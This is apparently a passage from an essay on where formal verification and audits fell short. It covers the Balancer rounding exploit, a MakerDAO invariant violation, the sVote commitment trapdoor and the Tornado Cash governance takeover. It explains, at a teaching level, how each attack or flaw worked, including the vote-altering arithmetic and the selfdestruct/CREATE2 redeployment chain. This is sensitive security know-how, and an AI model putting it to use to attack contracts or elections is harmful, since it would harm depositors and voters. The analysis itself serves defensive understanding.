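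With exact fractions, the pool in the example starts with 19.046 scaled units of A, and the trader takes 17.988, leaving 1.058. The trader pays 1,700 B for the 17 A and gets 1,700 B back by returning them. The gain is zero, so a prover that worked with exact fractions would confirm the round-trip property for code that loses money when it runs.

A proof can account for rounding. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025), a paper about another exchange, models the holdings X and Y as whole numbers and proves that one fee-free swap lowers their product by at most X′, the new value of X. If neither holding ever exceeds B, n swaps lower the product by at most nB.

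This loss is small for a full pool, but the bound doesn't protect a nearly empty one. If X is close to B and only 18 units of the other token remain, the product is about 18B. The attacker's 25 rounds contained 75 swaps, for which the bound allows a loss of 75B, more than the whole product. A useful proof for Balancer would also have needed a minimum balance, or rounding that never favours the trader.

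### Which audits came before the vulnerable code

The rounding function was in Balancer's code from early 2021. It was harmless then because the scaling factors only adjusted for the number of decimals in each token, so multiplying by them gave whole numbers. A comment in the code warned that rounding errors would appear if another contract overrode the function that supplied the factors. Brener and colleagues trace the first such override to 16 July 2021. The pool type later renamed ComposableStablePool got one on 20 September.

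The table combines their dates with those of Trail of Bits and with Balancer's own list of audits.

| Review | Scope | State of the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | Vault, Weighted and Stable Pools | Not yet written |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Vault, Weighted and Stable Pools | Not yet written |
| Certora, April 2021 | Vault | Not yet written |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to Stable Pool and StableMath | In other pools, outside the scope |
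| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear and Stable Phantom Pools | Present, and the auditors flagged the rounding |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pool | Present, but StableMath was outside the scope |
| Certora, June–September 2022 | Composable Stable Pool | Present |

The October 2021 review came closest to catching the flaw. Trail of Bits reported a rounding problem in how Linear Pools used StableMath, but could not tell whether it was exploitable and marked it as "undetermined severity". The firm recommended extensive tests of rounding directions. It now says the attacker used the same vulnerability against the Composable Stable Pools.

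OpenZeppelin is defending its own record, but the dates support its account. Certora has no such defence for its 2022 work and doesn't offer one. It says the properties were too weak.

### What Certora checked in version 3

Certora and Trail of Bits both confirmed that Balancer v3, released before the attack, was not vulnerable to it. In v3, all pools calculate with 18 decimals, the Vault does the scaling, and the code specifies a rounding direction for every calculation. Buffers, a simpler mechanism, replaced the composable pools.

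Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) again reports that the code is correct with respect to formal rules, this time written by Certora alone. One of them, `swappingBackAndForth`, is the round-trip property. The Vault's calculations were too complex for the prover to handle in full, so Certora proved this rule for a simplified pool and added ordinary tests where it couldn't prove the code end to end. Certora argues that even in a simple pool the prover checks every possible value, including tiny balances and very uneven ones. That argument is good if the simplified pool rounds exactly as the real ones do. Otherwise, the rule could miss the same kind of error that the StableMath abstraction could hide. Certora says only that the rule makes such attacks "highly unlikely".

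The redesign also brought new risks. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), a six-week review, lists 21 issues. Three were high-severity, and each would have let someone drain the Vault. Two of the three involved the new buffers, and none was a rounding error.

### What "verified" led users to expect

In defence of the 2022 work, both properties appear to have held throughout the attack. The attacker never created pool tokens out of nothing, and even the extremely cheap purchase at the end put some assets into the pool. Certora's summary was also carefully worded, because "correct with respect to the formal rules" covers only those rules.

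But a depositor would have had trouble finding out what the rules were. The summary lists contracts but not properties, so someone who saw ComposableStablePool there could reasonably conclude that swaps in it were safe. Balancer also encouraged confidence by telling developers in its documentation that its partnership with Certora "strengthens the soundness of the code base". It did warn, in its list of audits, that audits were no guarantee of correctness and that some contracts had changed afterwards.

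Even after the attack, Certora described the two properties too generously, writing that they ensured that "user balances always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool". But in the attack, depositors kept all their pool tokens while most of the assets behind them disappeared.

It is harder to judge whether Certora should have thought of the missing properties in 2022. Trail of Bits says that the industry did not then see rounding as a major risk, and Barda and colleagues blame a habit of testing single operations instead of their combined effect. Yet Balancer had received a written warning about rounding in 2021, and the share-value property was already in use elsewhere. The prover might have failed on the real arithmetic, as it partly did for version 3, but the report could still have listed the round-trip property as unproved. Depositors could then have seen that nobody had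 ruled out a profit from repeated swaps.

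## MakerDAO, 2022: administrators could break the stablecoin's central equation

The proofs about Dexter and Balancer succeeded because the specifications left out a property. In 2022, engineers from MakerDAO and Certora added a property missing from earlier proofs about MakerDAO's contracts. The new proof failed because administrators could call two privileged functions in an order that broke the central equation of DAI, MakerDAO's stablecoin. The flaw was accidental, and nothing published suggests that anyone used it.

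### Where DAI comes from

DAI is a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price, in this case one US dollar. A borrower locks up other assets as collateral in a loan account, which MakerDAO calls a vault, and receives newly created DAI. To get the collateral back, the borrower repays the DAI plus a fee. If the collateral sells for less than the loan, the shortfall becomes unbacked debt, and the holders of MakerDAO's voting token, MKR, are responsible for it.

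Every DAI should therefore have a matching debt:

all DAI in existence = debt of all vaults + unbacked debt

In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein call this the Fundamental Equation of DAI. Barry worked for MakerDAO and Kirstein for Certora. MakerDAO's developers had known the equation since at least 2018 and thought it could be proved mathematically. In May 2022, about $10 billion of collateral backed about $6.5 billion of DAI.

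The Vat, the contract that keeps the accounts, calculates what each vault owes instead of storing it, because fees build up constantly and updating every vault each time would be infeasible. For each vault type, meaning each kind of collateral, it stores the total "normalised" debt and a rate that starts at 1 and grows with the fees. The real debt is the product of the two. If the rate is 1.1 and someone borrows 110 DAI, the normalised debt goes up by 100. When the rate reaches 1.2, that borrower owes 120 DAI, although the normalised debt is still 100.

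### One function at a time, then all of them

The earlier proofs used the K framework, a toolkit for building provers. dapphub's *k-dss* specifies, for each function of each contract, the conditions for a call to succeed and the exact changes it makes to the contract's storage. The prover checks both successful and failing calls against the bytecode. For example, a successful call to `heal`, which cancels DAI against unbacked debt, lowers both totals by the same amount, so the equation stays true.

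The function `init` sets up a new vault type. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
init(type):                  // governance and trusted contracts only
    require rate[type] == 0
    rate[type] = 1
```

A K specification of `init` would require that the rate goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. The code does exactly that, so a proof would succeed. Whether the equation still holds depends on the normalised debt, which `init` doesn't check. For a new vault type the normalised debt is 0, and 0 × 1 adds no debt.

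Certora's prover could check the equation as an invariant over every function of the Vat, which is the "only if" kind of specification that caught `migrate` in Alice's vault. The engineers ran it while preparing modified contracts for other blockchains, and it reported a violation in `init`. In the counterexample, total DAI and unbacked debt were both 0, and one vault type had a rate of 0 but a normalised debt above 0. The equation held at first because that debt was multiplied by a rate of 0, and it failed once `init` set the rate to 1.

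This could have been a false alarm, because the prover starts from any state in which the invariant is true, including states that the contract can never reach. The engineers looked for a way to reach the state and quickly found one because they knew the Vat well. If they had just added the assumption that a vault type with rate 0 has no debt, `init` would have passed, but the specification would have contained a false assumption.

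The specification's one filter skipped only the fallback function, which always fails. If it had also skipped the functions reserved for administrators, the prover would have reported no violation.

### Two calls that break the equation

The missing step was `fold`, the function that changes a vault type's rate. It normally raises the rate to add fees, but it can also lower it, even to 0. Suppose there is only one vault type and no unbacked debt.

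| | Normalised debt | Rate | Vaults owe | DAI in existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1.1 | 110 | 110 |
| After `fold` lowers the rate by 1.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a second `init` | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

`fold` preserves the equation because it reduces the total DAI along with the debt, but the second `init` breaks it. The check in `init` is meant to stop anyone from setting up the same vault type twice, but it treats any type with a rate of 0 as new.

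Borrowers would then owe 100 DAI that don't exist. New loans wouldn't close the gap, because each one adds as much debt as DAI. Barry and Kirstein expected that such a shortage could push DAI above one dollar and make it hard for borrowers to repay. They were highly confident that no other sequence of calls breaks the equation, because `init` needs a rate of 0, nobody can borrow at a rate of 0, and only `fold` can lower a rate.

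Their check was also incomplete because it assumed that the Vat's running totals match the individual balances, which a full proof of the equation would have to show. The result still holds, because one real counterexample is enough to refute the equation.

### A fuzzer finds the same bug

Like camlCase's property-based tests of Dexter, a fuzzer checks a stated property on random inputs. For a smart contract, these are usually random sequences of calls. For *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024), Trail of Bits wrote the equation as a short Solidity function and ran its fuzzer, Echidna, on the old code. Echidna found a way to break the equation in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. Within minutes, it also found a bug in the lending platform Compound that Certora had discovered with its prover. The code for both runs is public in *fuzz vs fv*.

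The bug stayed hidden for four years even though finding it didn't require a prover. MakerDAO already used fuzzing, audits and a bug bounty, but apparently nobody had run a fuzzer on this equation with `fold` and `init` among the calls it could try. A fuzzing setup that leaves out privileged callers has the same gap as a proof that filters them out. Trail of Bits says that writing good invariants is 80% of the work and that the choice of tool is secondary.

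The comparison favored the fuzzer, though. Trail of Bits, which sells fuzzing services, picked two bugs that others had already published, so it knew which property to test and that there was a bug to find. Fuzzing also can't prove that a fix is correct: after `init` is repaired, a month without a violation is decent evidence that the repair works, but it isn't a proof.

Random search is also bad at finding bugs that depend on one exact value. *Using automatic analysis tools with MakerDAO contracts* discusses an earlier bug in MakerDAO's voting contract, DSChief. Every sequence of calls that triggers the bug includes a call with one particular hashed address, which a random generator has almost no chance of producing.

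Trail of Bits is right that proofs about complex code often cover less than people think, as when Certora used a stand-in for Balancer's StableMath. Running a fuzzer and then a prover on a small contract like the Vat would take little effort, and Trail of Bits recommends roughly that order.

### Why no funds were at risk

Only governance (MKR holders acting by vote) and contracts it trusts can call `fold` and `init`. Barry and Kirstein point out that governance could already do much worse damage in other ways. Its decisions take effect only after a delay, so users can leave before a malicious one does. In 2022, a minority of MKR holders could trigger a shutdown that would have unwound the whole system.

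This is a good argument about malicious votes, since the bug gave voters no new power. It is weaker for the trusted contracts, which run their own code without a vote, so users depend on that code being correct.

Barry and Kirstein promised a fix for future deployments on other chains but didn't mention one for the original. MakerDAO renamed itself Sky in August 2024 but kept the old ledger. *Sky — USDS & sUSDS* (2026), a risk report for the investment platform Yearn, lists the Vat among the older contracts still in use in May 2026, when it recorded about $13.2 billion of debt. The two calls presumably still work there.

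### A power with a notice period

"All DAI has a matching debt" was false as a statement about every possible call. "All DAI has a matching debt unless governance votes otherwise, and users get 48 hours' notice" is a weaker guarantee, but users can check it and plan around it. It can also be written as a specification that a privileged change takes effect only if a vote scheduled it at least 48 hours earlier. A prover can test this against every entry point and would report any privileged function that bypasses the delay as a counterexample. Alice's `migrate` had no delay, and her promise to Bob didn't mention the function, so he had nothing to check and no time to react.

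Advance notice helps only people who can leave. If Alice had to announce a migration two days ahead, Bob would learn that his coins were going, but he still couldn't withdraw them before day 30. DAI holders, by contrast, can sell. They can also swap DAI, or Sky's newer stablecoin USDS, one for one into USDC, a dollar token issued by Circle.

Coin Insider's *USDS Supply Falls Over 30% as $1.5B Leaves Sky Facility* reports that in a run on 19 November 2026, holders used that exit to withdraw more than $1.5 billion of USDC in a day, after an investigation linked some past swaps to hackers. USDS stayed close to one dollar, but the facility had only about $1 billion left against $3.2 billion of remaining USDS, and it also serves DAI holders. In a larger run, people who reacted late would have to sell on the market at whatever price they could get.

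Others can also close the exit without warning. Governance can halt the swaps immediately, without waiting out the delay, although according to *Sky — USDS & sUSDS* it had never done so by May 2026. A hostile majority could therefore halt the swaps first and then schedule its real change. Circle can freeze USDC, and UA.News' *Analysts identify $518 mln in risky wallet transactions through Sky crypto protocol* notes that all of the facility's reserves are held at a single address. USDS holders could still convert to DAI, because nobody can switch off that converter, but DAI depends on the same ledger and the same voters.

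Governance also sets the length of the delay. MakerDAO once considered raising it from 48 to 72 hours, to give users more time to notice an attack. The vote that launched USDS in 2024 shortened it, according to Sky's announcement. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* proposed another cut in February 2025 to protect against attacks on governance, presumably because a delay slows down defenders too. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes complaints about how quickly the emergency proposal went through.

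By April 2025 the delay was 18 hours. A year later it was 24 hours, and Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) proposed doubling it. By 20 May 2026 it was back at 48 hours. A cut takes effect only after the existing delay has passed, so holders get advance notice of it. Still, someone who bought DAI expecting two days' warning would have had less than one day in the spring of 2025.

The delay also gives voters time to cancel a decision. ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* describes a contract that, once it receives enough votes, removes a scheduled action from the queue. This works only if honest voters can outvote the attackers before the delay ends.

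### Whether anyone can upgrade or freeze USDS

Holders use USDS through a fixed address, but a governance vote can replace the code behind it after the 48-hour delay. A vote can also give any address the right to create unlimited USDS. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the USDS Smart Contracts* (2024) classes governance as "fully trusted", so its security claims don't cover what voters do.

It is less clear whether USDS can be frozen. In August 2024, when users noticed plans for a freeze function, MakerDAO's co-founder Rune Christensen confirmed it. He said the option would be built into the code but off at launch, according to CoinDesk's *Maker, Now Rebranded to Sky, Draws Ire From DeFi Community* (2024). But ChainSecurity's description of the contract, finished a month later, includes no freeze function. The option seems to be the power to upgrade the contract. Nobody can freeze USDS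 with the code that ChainSecurity reviewed, but governance could add a freeze with two days' notice. Exame's *Criptomoeda afunda 20% com notícia de uso por hackers* (2026) describes USDS and DAI as impossible to freeze, but that would stop being true of USDS if governance voted to add a freeze.

Christensen also said that DAI "is an immutable smart contract and cannot be altered". That describes the token's code, but the Vat behind it still has privileged functions, such as `fold` and `init`, that let administrators change what DAI holders and borrowers rely on without changing any code.

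Sky discloses the upgrade power, mostly in places that developers read. The project's README names the upgrade mechanism, and its developer documentation links to the audits. The "About USDS" paragraph in a press release from the Sky Frontier Foundation (2026) mentions governance and "parameter changes" but not upgrades or freezing.

Even the technical documentation was out of date for a while. The README said that only the contract that creates and destroys USDS should have privileged access to the token. In May 2024 the developers made the token upgradeable, which required giving governance access as well, but they left that sentence in. ChainSecurity reported the mismatch as a low-severity finding, and the developers deleted the sentence before launch.

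## Swiss Post, 2019: voting proofs that assumed nobody held a secret

sVote was an internet voting system that the Spanish company Scytl built for Swiss Post, the national postal service. At every election it was meant to produce mathematical evidence that nobody had changed the votes, and Scytl had written a security proof to show that people could rely on this evidence. In March 2019, three researchers showed how an insider could change votes and still pass every check. The security proof took for granted that nobody held a certain secret, but sVote's own code created that secret. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, and Switzerland had never used the affected version in a real vote.

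### Why the servers shuffle the votes

An election has to keep votes secret and show that the count is right. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, illustrates the conflict between these goals with ballots that carry the voters' names. With such ballots, everyone can check that the right people voted, but no vote is secret.

sVote encrypted each vote on the voter's device and mixed the votes before decrypting them. Four servers took turns. Each received the list of encrypted votes, re-encrypted them so that they looked different, changed their order and passed them on. If at least one server kept its new order secret, nobody could trace a decrypted vote back to a voter.

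A server that changes how every vote looks could also replace some of the votes. Each server therefore had to supply a shuffle proof, which is meant to show that the votes coming out are the same ones that went in, without revealing how they were reordered. In its slides for the 2017 security conference Swiss Cyber Storm, Scytl promised that this proof shows the mixing process has not manipulated the votes.

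### What Swiss rules asked for

Four cantons had used version 1.0 of sVote since 2016, with permission to offer it to up to half of their voters. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that this version needed only "individual verifiability". Voters received a sheet of secret codes by post and compared them with the codes the system sent back after they voted.

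Version 2.1 was meant for all voters, so it also needed a form of "universal verifiability", meaning that auditors had to be able to detect a manipulated result as long as at least one server-side component was honest. The rules also required that the source code be published.

The rules called for a cryptographic proof and a symbolic proof of the protocol itself. A cryptographic proof shows that anyone who could cheat could also solve a mathematical problem that experts consider infeasible. A symbolic proof treats encryption as unbreakable and checks, usually by machine, whether any exchange of messages lets an attacker succeed. Both proofs cover a model of the protocol and don't directly cover the code. An archive at the University of Fribourg lists an audit of the protocol's models and proofs that ran from January to May 2017.

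### A commitment that opens two ways

Shuffle proofs rely on cryptographic commitments, which are numbers that fix hidden values. The party making one publishes the number and can later "open" it by revealing the value and the randomness that hid it. The commitment should be binding, meaning that the party can't open it to a different value. This differs from a strategic commitment, by which a party limits its own later choices.

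The type that sVote used is named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. A toy version works modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Two numbers are public, g = 2 and h = 8. To commit to a value m, the author picks a random number r and publishes

C = gᵐ × hʳ modulo 23

Committing to 5 with randomness 4 gives 18:

- 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
- 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 2.
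- 9 × 2 = 18.

The same 18 also opens as a commitment to 9 with randomness 10:

- 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6.
- 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824, which leaves 3.
- 6 × 3 = 18.

The author can find this other opening because they know that 8 = 2³. The commitment is therefore 2 raised to the power m + 3r, modulo 23, and powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. The two openings have exponents 5 + 12 = 17 and 9 + 30 = 39. Both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, so both give the commitment 18. The author can open 18 to any value from 0 to 10 in the same way.

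The exponent 3 is a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder open a commitment to a different value. In the toy version, anyone can find it by trying the 11 possibilities. sVote used a 2,048-bit prime, and nobody knows a feasible way to recover such an exponent at that size. But someone who chose 3 and calculated 8 from it already has the trapdoor.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, found that sVote's code created its parameters in exactly this way. Simplified, the function was:

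```
exponent = random number
return generator ^ exponent
```

Each mixing server made its own parameters with this function, so each had the trapdoor, at least briefly. The commitments were binding only if the server then erased the exponents, and it could not prove that it had done so. The parameters look perfectly random whether or not someone kept the exponents.

sVote's commitments held lists of values, with one public number H for the randomness and another, Gᵢ, for each value aᵢ. If Gᵢ = H^eᵢ and the server knows every eᵢ, it can open the commitment to any other list of values bᵢ by changing the randomness to

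r′ = r + Σ eᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

In the toy version, H is 8 and the only G is 2. Since 8⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, e is 4, and r′ = 4 + 4 × (5 − 9) = −12, which is 10 modulo 11.

### How a server could change a vote

sVote used a shuffle proof designed by Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. Its core can be shown with four votes, for candidates numbered 2, 2, 3 and 7. The server commits to the new order of the votes. It then receives an unpredictable challenge number, here 10, and gives the four votes the weights 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. When a vote moves, its weight moves with it. The server commits to the weights in their new order and has to pass two checks:

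- **Rearrangement:** the committed weights are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in some order.
- **Product:** raising each vote to its weight and multiplying the results gives the same answer before and after the shuffle.

Suppose the server changes the second vote from 2 to 3, leaving the order alone for simplicity.

| | Votes | Weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shuffle | 2, 2, 3, 7 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 2¹¹⁰ × 3¹⁰⁰⁰ × 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
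| Altered votes, honest weights | 2, 3, 3, 7 | 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 2¹⁰ × 3¹¹⁰⁰ × 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Altered votes, false weights | 2, 3, 3, 7 | 110, 0, 1,000, 10,000 | 2¹¹⁰ × 3¹⁰⁰⁰ × 7¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

The altered list fails the product check with honest weights and the rearrangement check with false ones. A binding commitment forces the server to use the same weights for both checks. With the trapdoor, the server can treat one commitment as the honest weights for the rearrangement check and as the false weights for the product check. Both checks then pass, even though the altered list has moved candidate 3 ahead of candidate 2.

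Lewis and colleagues published transcripts, the proof records that auditors check, for this same change from (2, 2, 3, 7) to (2, 3, 3, 7). The transcripts passed verification in the real system.

In practice the votes are encrypted during the checks, so the server also has to make the encryption randomness balance. For this attack it needs to know the randomness used to encrypt the votes it changes, which it could get from hacked voting devices. sVote was required to stop attackers from changing votes even if they controlled voters' devices, so it should have withstood this attack.

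In another attack, the last server needs no such help, because it can decrypt the votes before it mixes them. It can change them into votes for a chosen candidate only if the election encodes candidates as numbers in a suitable way. Otherwise, it could still pick out votes for other candidates and make them invalid.

No change to the audit could have revealed either attack afterwards. Honest servers later in the sequence wouldn't have helped either, because they would have correctly shuffled the altered votes. One dishonest server could therefore defeat a guarantee that was supposed to hold as long as one component was honest.

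### An assumption about the setup

Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that Scytl's security proof contained an error. It simply modelled the mixing as sound, based on an informal reading of Bayer and Groth's own proof, and left out how the servers generate the commitment parameters. In the form of a Hoare triple, the relevant part looks roughly like this:

{nobody knows an exponent that links the parameters} a server mixes the votes and its shuffle proof passes {the votes that came out are the votes that went in}

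As far as anyone knows, the triple is true. But its precondition was false at the start of every run, because the server had just chosen the exponents, and became true only if the server erased them. The proof wasn't vacuous, since the precondition can be true, but nothing in sVote ensured that it was.

Bayer and Groth had stated that their scheme depends on this assumption, although Lewis and colleagues thought the wording might confuse a non-specialist. sVote's protocol specification described the unsafe way of generating parameters, and its verification specification didn't mention checking them. As with Dexter, comparing the code with the specification would not have exposed the problem.

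The code contained a safe method. Scytl told Computer Business Review (2019) that a verifiable random mechanism "was already implemented in the voting system but had not been activated". According to Haines and colleagues, the code was so convoluted that, as far as they knew, none of the official auditors noticed.

Haines and colleagues suspect that the word "independent" causes many such mistakes. The commitments need independent generators, which in cryptography means that nobody knows an exponent linking them. In probability, it means only that knowing one number doesn't change the chances of another. Generators made with randomly chosen exponents are independent only in the probabilistic sense. They also found the same unsafe method in other voting libraries, including both mixing programs from the Stadium research project. One library, UniCrypt, was safe for one kind of mathematical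 group and unsafe for another, and changing about three lines would usually switch a system to the unsafe kind.

They also found a flaw where the security proof and the code disagreed. Scytl's security report described a method that appeared sound for a server to prove it had decrypted a vote correctly. The protocol specification and the code used a different method, which let a cheating server turn valid votes into nonsense. That attack would probably have attracted attention, because invalid votes should not have reached the count.

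Lewis and colleagues wrote that the trapdoor could have come from well-intentioned people misunderstanding a complex protocol, but that anyone planting a weakness would choose one that looked like an accident. They said they saw no evidence either way.

### The replies from Swiss Post and Scytl

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* accepted the finding and said that Scytl had already corrected the code. It also said that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's secured computers and help from several insiders. Those requirements affect how likely an attack was, but the guarantee still failed, because it was meant to protect voters from insiders. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) found that the system did not produce conclusive proofs and so failed to meet the legal requirements.

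Swiss Post also said that the error had been identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl called this a misinterpretation two days later, according to an archive note at the University of Fribourg (2019). If Swiss Post was right, the gap remained for more than a year after someone found it. That would be a worse failure of process than an oversight, but it would not be evidence that anyone left the gap deliberately.

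Swiss Post was running a public hacking test at the time. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that none of the roughly 3,200 participants got into the system and that none of the 16 confirmed findings was critical. People who read the source code, however, reported three critical errors. Lewis and colleagues had not joined the official programme, whose terms restricted publication. They worked from a copy of the code circulating online.

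After the test, Swiss Post suspended its e-voting, including the older version that the four cantons used. The older version had no universal verifiability, so the shuffle trapdoor didn't affect it, but it had a different error that could have produced invalid votes. Swiss Post ruled out manipulation of earlier votes because decryption would have exposed any invalid ones.

### A live election in New South Wales

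The Australian state of New South Wales used Scytl's software in its own voting system, iVote. The system opened for a state election on 11 March 2019, the day before the researchers published. According to the company's account to the state parliament (Campbell, 2020, *Scytl response to questions on notice*), Scytl found the same flaw in iVote and delivered a patch on 15 March, eight days before election day.

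iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission confirms iVote contains critical Scytl crypto defect* reports that the electoral commission closed iVote for maintenance on the evening of 12 March, citing reports of a usability problem, but called the system safe to use in the election. The commission argued that the mixing machine had no connection to any other computer, so an attacker would need physical access, the right credentials and altered software. This kept outsiders away, but voters still had to trust the people with access. The timing gave better protection, because mixing took place only after voting ended, and the patch, if installed as planned, would have removed the trapdoor before anyone could use it.

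Voters cast 234,404 votes through iVote, 4.9% of the total, according to iTnews' *iVote uptake falls short in NSW election*. The commission later said there was "no indication of any interference", according to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election*. Nobody has reported any use of the trapdoor, there or in Switzerland. But a successful attack would have left no trace in the proofs, so the patch is stronger evidence than the lack of signs that nobody used the trapdoor in New South Wales.

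iVote's source code was not open to public review at the time. Haines and colleagues think that without the Swiss publication rule, the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election.

### Parameters that anyone can recalculate

Scytl's repair followed a method in FIPS 186-4, a US government standard. The software puts a public text, such as the name of the election, through a hash function, which can't feasibly be reversed and turns any text into a number that looks random. It then raises that number to a fixed power so that the result lies in the right group.

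In the toy version the fixed power is 2. If the hash gives 10, then 10² = 100, which leaves 8 after division by 23. This is the same h as before, but now nobody started from the exponent 3. A cheat who chose an exponent first would have to find a text whose hash leads to the matching number. Auditors need to repeat the calculation from the public text, because otherwise a server could go back to the old method unnoticed.

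Lewis and colleagues considered the method appropriate but had not seen Scytl's implementation. They also warned that the numbers defining the group, such as the large prime, need the same treatment. Haines and colleagues showed why by taking a few hours on an ordinary laptop to find a 2,046-bit prime modulo which 11⁵⁹² equals 53³⁵⁷. In an election where 11 stood for "yes" and 53 for "no", a hacked voting device and a dishonest server could use that relation to record a "no" and still show the voter the code for "yes".

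### The later Swiss system

In autumn 2019 Swiss Post decided to continue without Scytl, and it later bought the rights to the source code, according to its article *An e-voting system for Switzerland and by Switzerland*. An early review of the new system, published by the Swiss government, found that the code and the verification specification were unfinished and that the software was hard to match to its specification.

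The rules changed too, and the *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* lists what must be trustworthy for the election proofs to hold: the designated trustworthy part of the system, the printing of the voting papers and the auditors' own tools. Independent bodies commissioned by the Swiss Federal Chancellery now examine the system's protocol, software and operation.

Larraia, Finogina and Costa (2022) also wrote a new security proof for sVote 2.2.1, part of Scytl's line of the software. They derived their assumptions about who is honest from the ordinance, with quotations to support each reading. This makes the proof easier to compare with the official promise, but someone still has to check that the running system satisfies the assumptions.

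Cantons began using Swiss Post's new system in June 2023. In its 2024 hacking test, Swiss Post counted around 9,500 attacks from 6,923 internet addresses. Nobody got in, and the company confirmed one minor finding unrelated to security. But nobody got in during the 2019 test either, when the trapdoor was in the code, so the 2024 result is weak evidence that the new system has no flaws of that kind.

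The examinations of the code and protocol are more informative. A Swiss Federal Chancellery report, which cites a December 2025 record on rebuilding the control components' infrastructure, confirms that Swiss Post had addressed earlier departures from the ordinance. It lists three more, all resulting from a literal reading of the ordinance. One concerns electronic signature certificates that may be just as secure as the prescribed kind.

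## Tornado Cash, 2023: a proposal whose description left out a self-destruct function

On 20 May 2023, an attacker took over the voting system of Tornado Cash, a service that makes payments on Ethereum hard to trace. Token holders had approved a proposal whose description didn't mention that it contained a function for deleting its own code. After the vote, the attacker deleted that code and put different code at the same address. Voters could review the proposal, but nobody had formally verified it. The omission was deliberate, whereas nothing published points to intent at Dexter, Balancer, MakerDAO or Swiss Post.

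### Proposals that were themselves contracts

Tornado Cash is a mixer. Users pay ether into a shared pool from one address and later withdraw the same amount to another, so that outsiders can't link the two. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 over alleged money laundering. Nobody can change the code of its main pools, but holders of its token, TORN, vote on matters such as spending and new features. An organisation run by such votes is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

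Tornado Cash's *Governance* (2023) describes how proposals worked three months before the attack. Anyone who had locked at least 1,000 TORN in the governance contract could submit one. Each proposal was a contract that its author had already put on the blockchain, and holders voted on whether to run the code at its address. Voting lasted five days and required at least 25,000 TORN in total votes. After a two-day delay, anyone had three days to execute a proposal that passed.

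The governance contract executed proposals with `delegatecall`, an instruction that runs another contract's code as if it were the caller's own. A proposal could therefore overwrite anything the governance contract stored, including the record of how many tokens each holder had locked.

Another version of the guide, Tornado Cash's *Governance*, told voters to read the proposal's source code and make sure it matched the description on the forum, or to ask someone they trusted if they couldn't read Solidity. It also told them to check that the source was "verified" on Etherscan, a website for browsing the blockchain. That label means only that the published source compiles to the bytecode at the address, regardless of what the code does.

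### How the attacker replaced the code

According to *TornadoCash Governance Takeover*, a reconstruction by the security firm Coinspect, the attacker withdrew 10 ether from Tornado Cash, exchanged it for 1,017 TORN and locked the tokens, which were just enough to submit a proposal.

This was Proposal 20, according to *Tornado Cash DAO Incident分析与POC* (2025). Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that it claimed to penalise cheating relayers, operators who submit withdrawals on users' behalf, with the same logic as an earlier proposal. The code did resemble Proposal 16, but it had an extra function, which AntTech's *Detailed Analysis of the Tornado Cash Governance Attack and Smart‑Contract Exploitation* prints:

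```
function emergencyStop() public onlyOwner {
    selfdestruct(payable(0));
}
```

At the time, `selfdestruct` deleted a contract's code and data. This function was the escape hatch, and a call from the owner triggered it.

Deleting a contract does not normally let anyone replace it, because a new contract gets a new address. Ethereum's `CREATE` instruction calculates that address from the creator's address and a counter that goes up with every contract the creator makes, so a second contract gets a different address. The `CREATE2` instruction uses the creator's address, a number the creator picks and the new contract's creation code, so a contract with different code normally gets a different address too.

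The attacker got around both obstacles with a chain of three contracts. A factory made a deployer with `CREATE2`, and the deployer made the proposal with `CREATE`.

| Step | Deployer's counter | Code at the proposal's address |
|---|---|---|
| Factory creates the deployer | 1 | None |
| Deployer creates the proposal | 2 | Reviewed code |
| Voters approve the proposal | 2 | Reviewed code |
| Attacker destroys both contracts | – | None |
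| Factory recreates the deployer | 1 | None |
| Deployer creates a second proposal | 2 | Attacker's code |

The deployer contract had the same code both times, so it returned to its old address. Its counter had reset, so the next contract it created took the proposal's old address, regardless of that contract's code. The attacker could have created the proposal directly with `CREATE2`, but Yajin Zhou of BlockSec, quoted by Rekt, thought this would have raised suspicion because `CREATE2` and self-destruct would have appeared together.

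When the attacker called the governance contract's `execute` function, it confirmed that the proposal had passed and that the address held a contract. The new code then recorded a balance of 10,000 locked TORN for each of 100 accounts, which the attacker had set up earlier by locking zero TORN in each. Rekt reports that people had noticed the odd deposits the week before and dismissed them as a failed attack.

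In *SoK*, a study of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) call the added function a "critical and deliberate difference" from the earlier proposal. The attacker's conduct supports that description. An honest author has no obvious need for a deployer that can be destroyed and rebuilt, and the attacker used that ability between the vote and the execution to take control.

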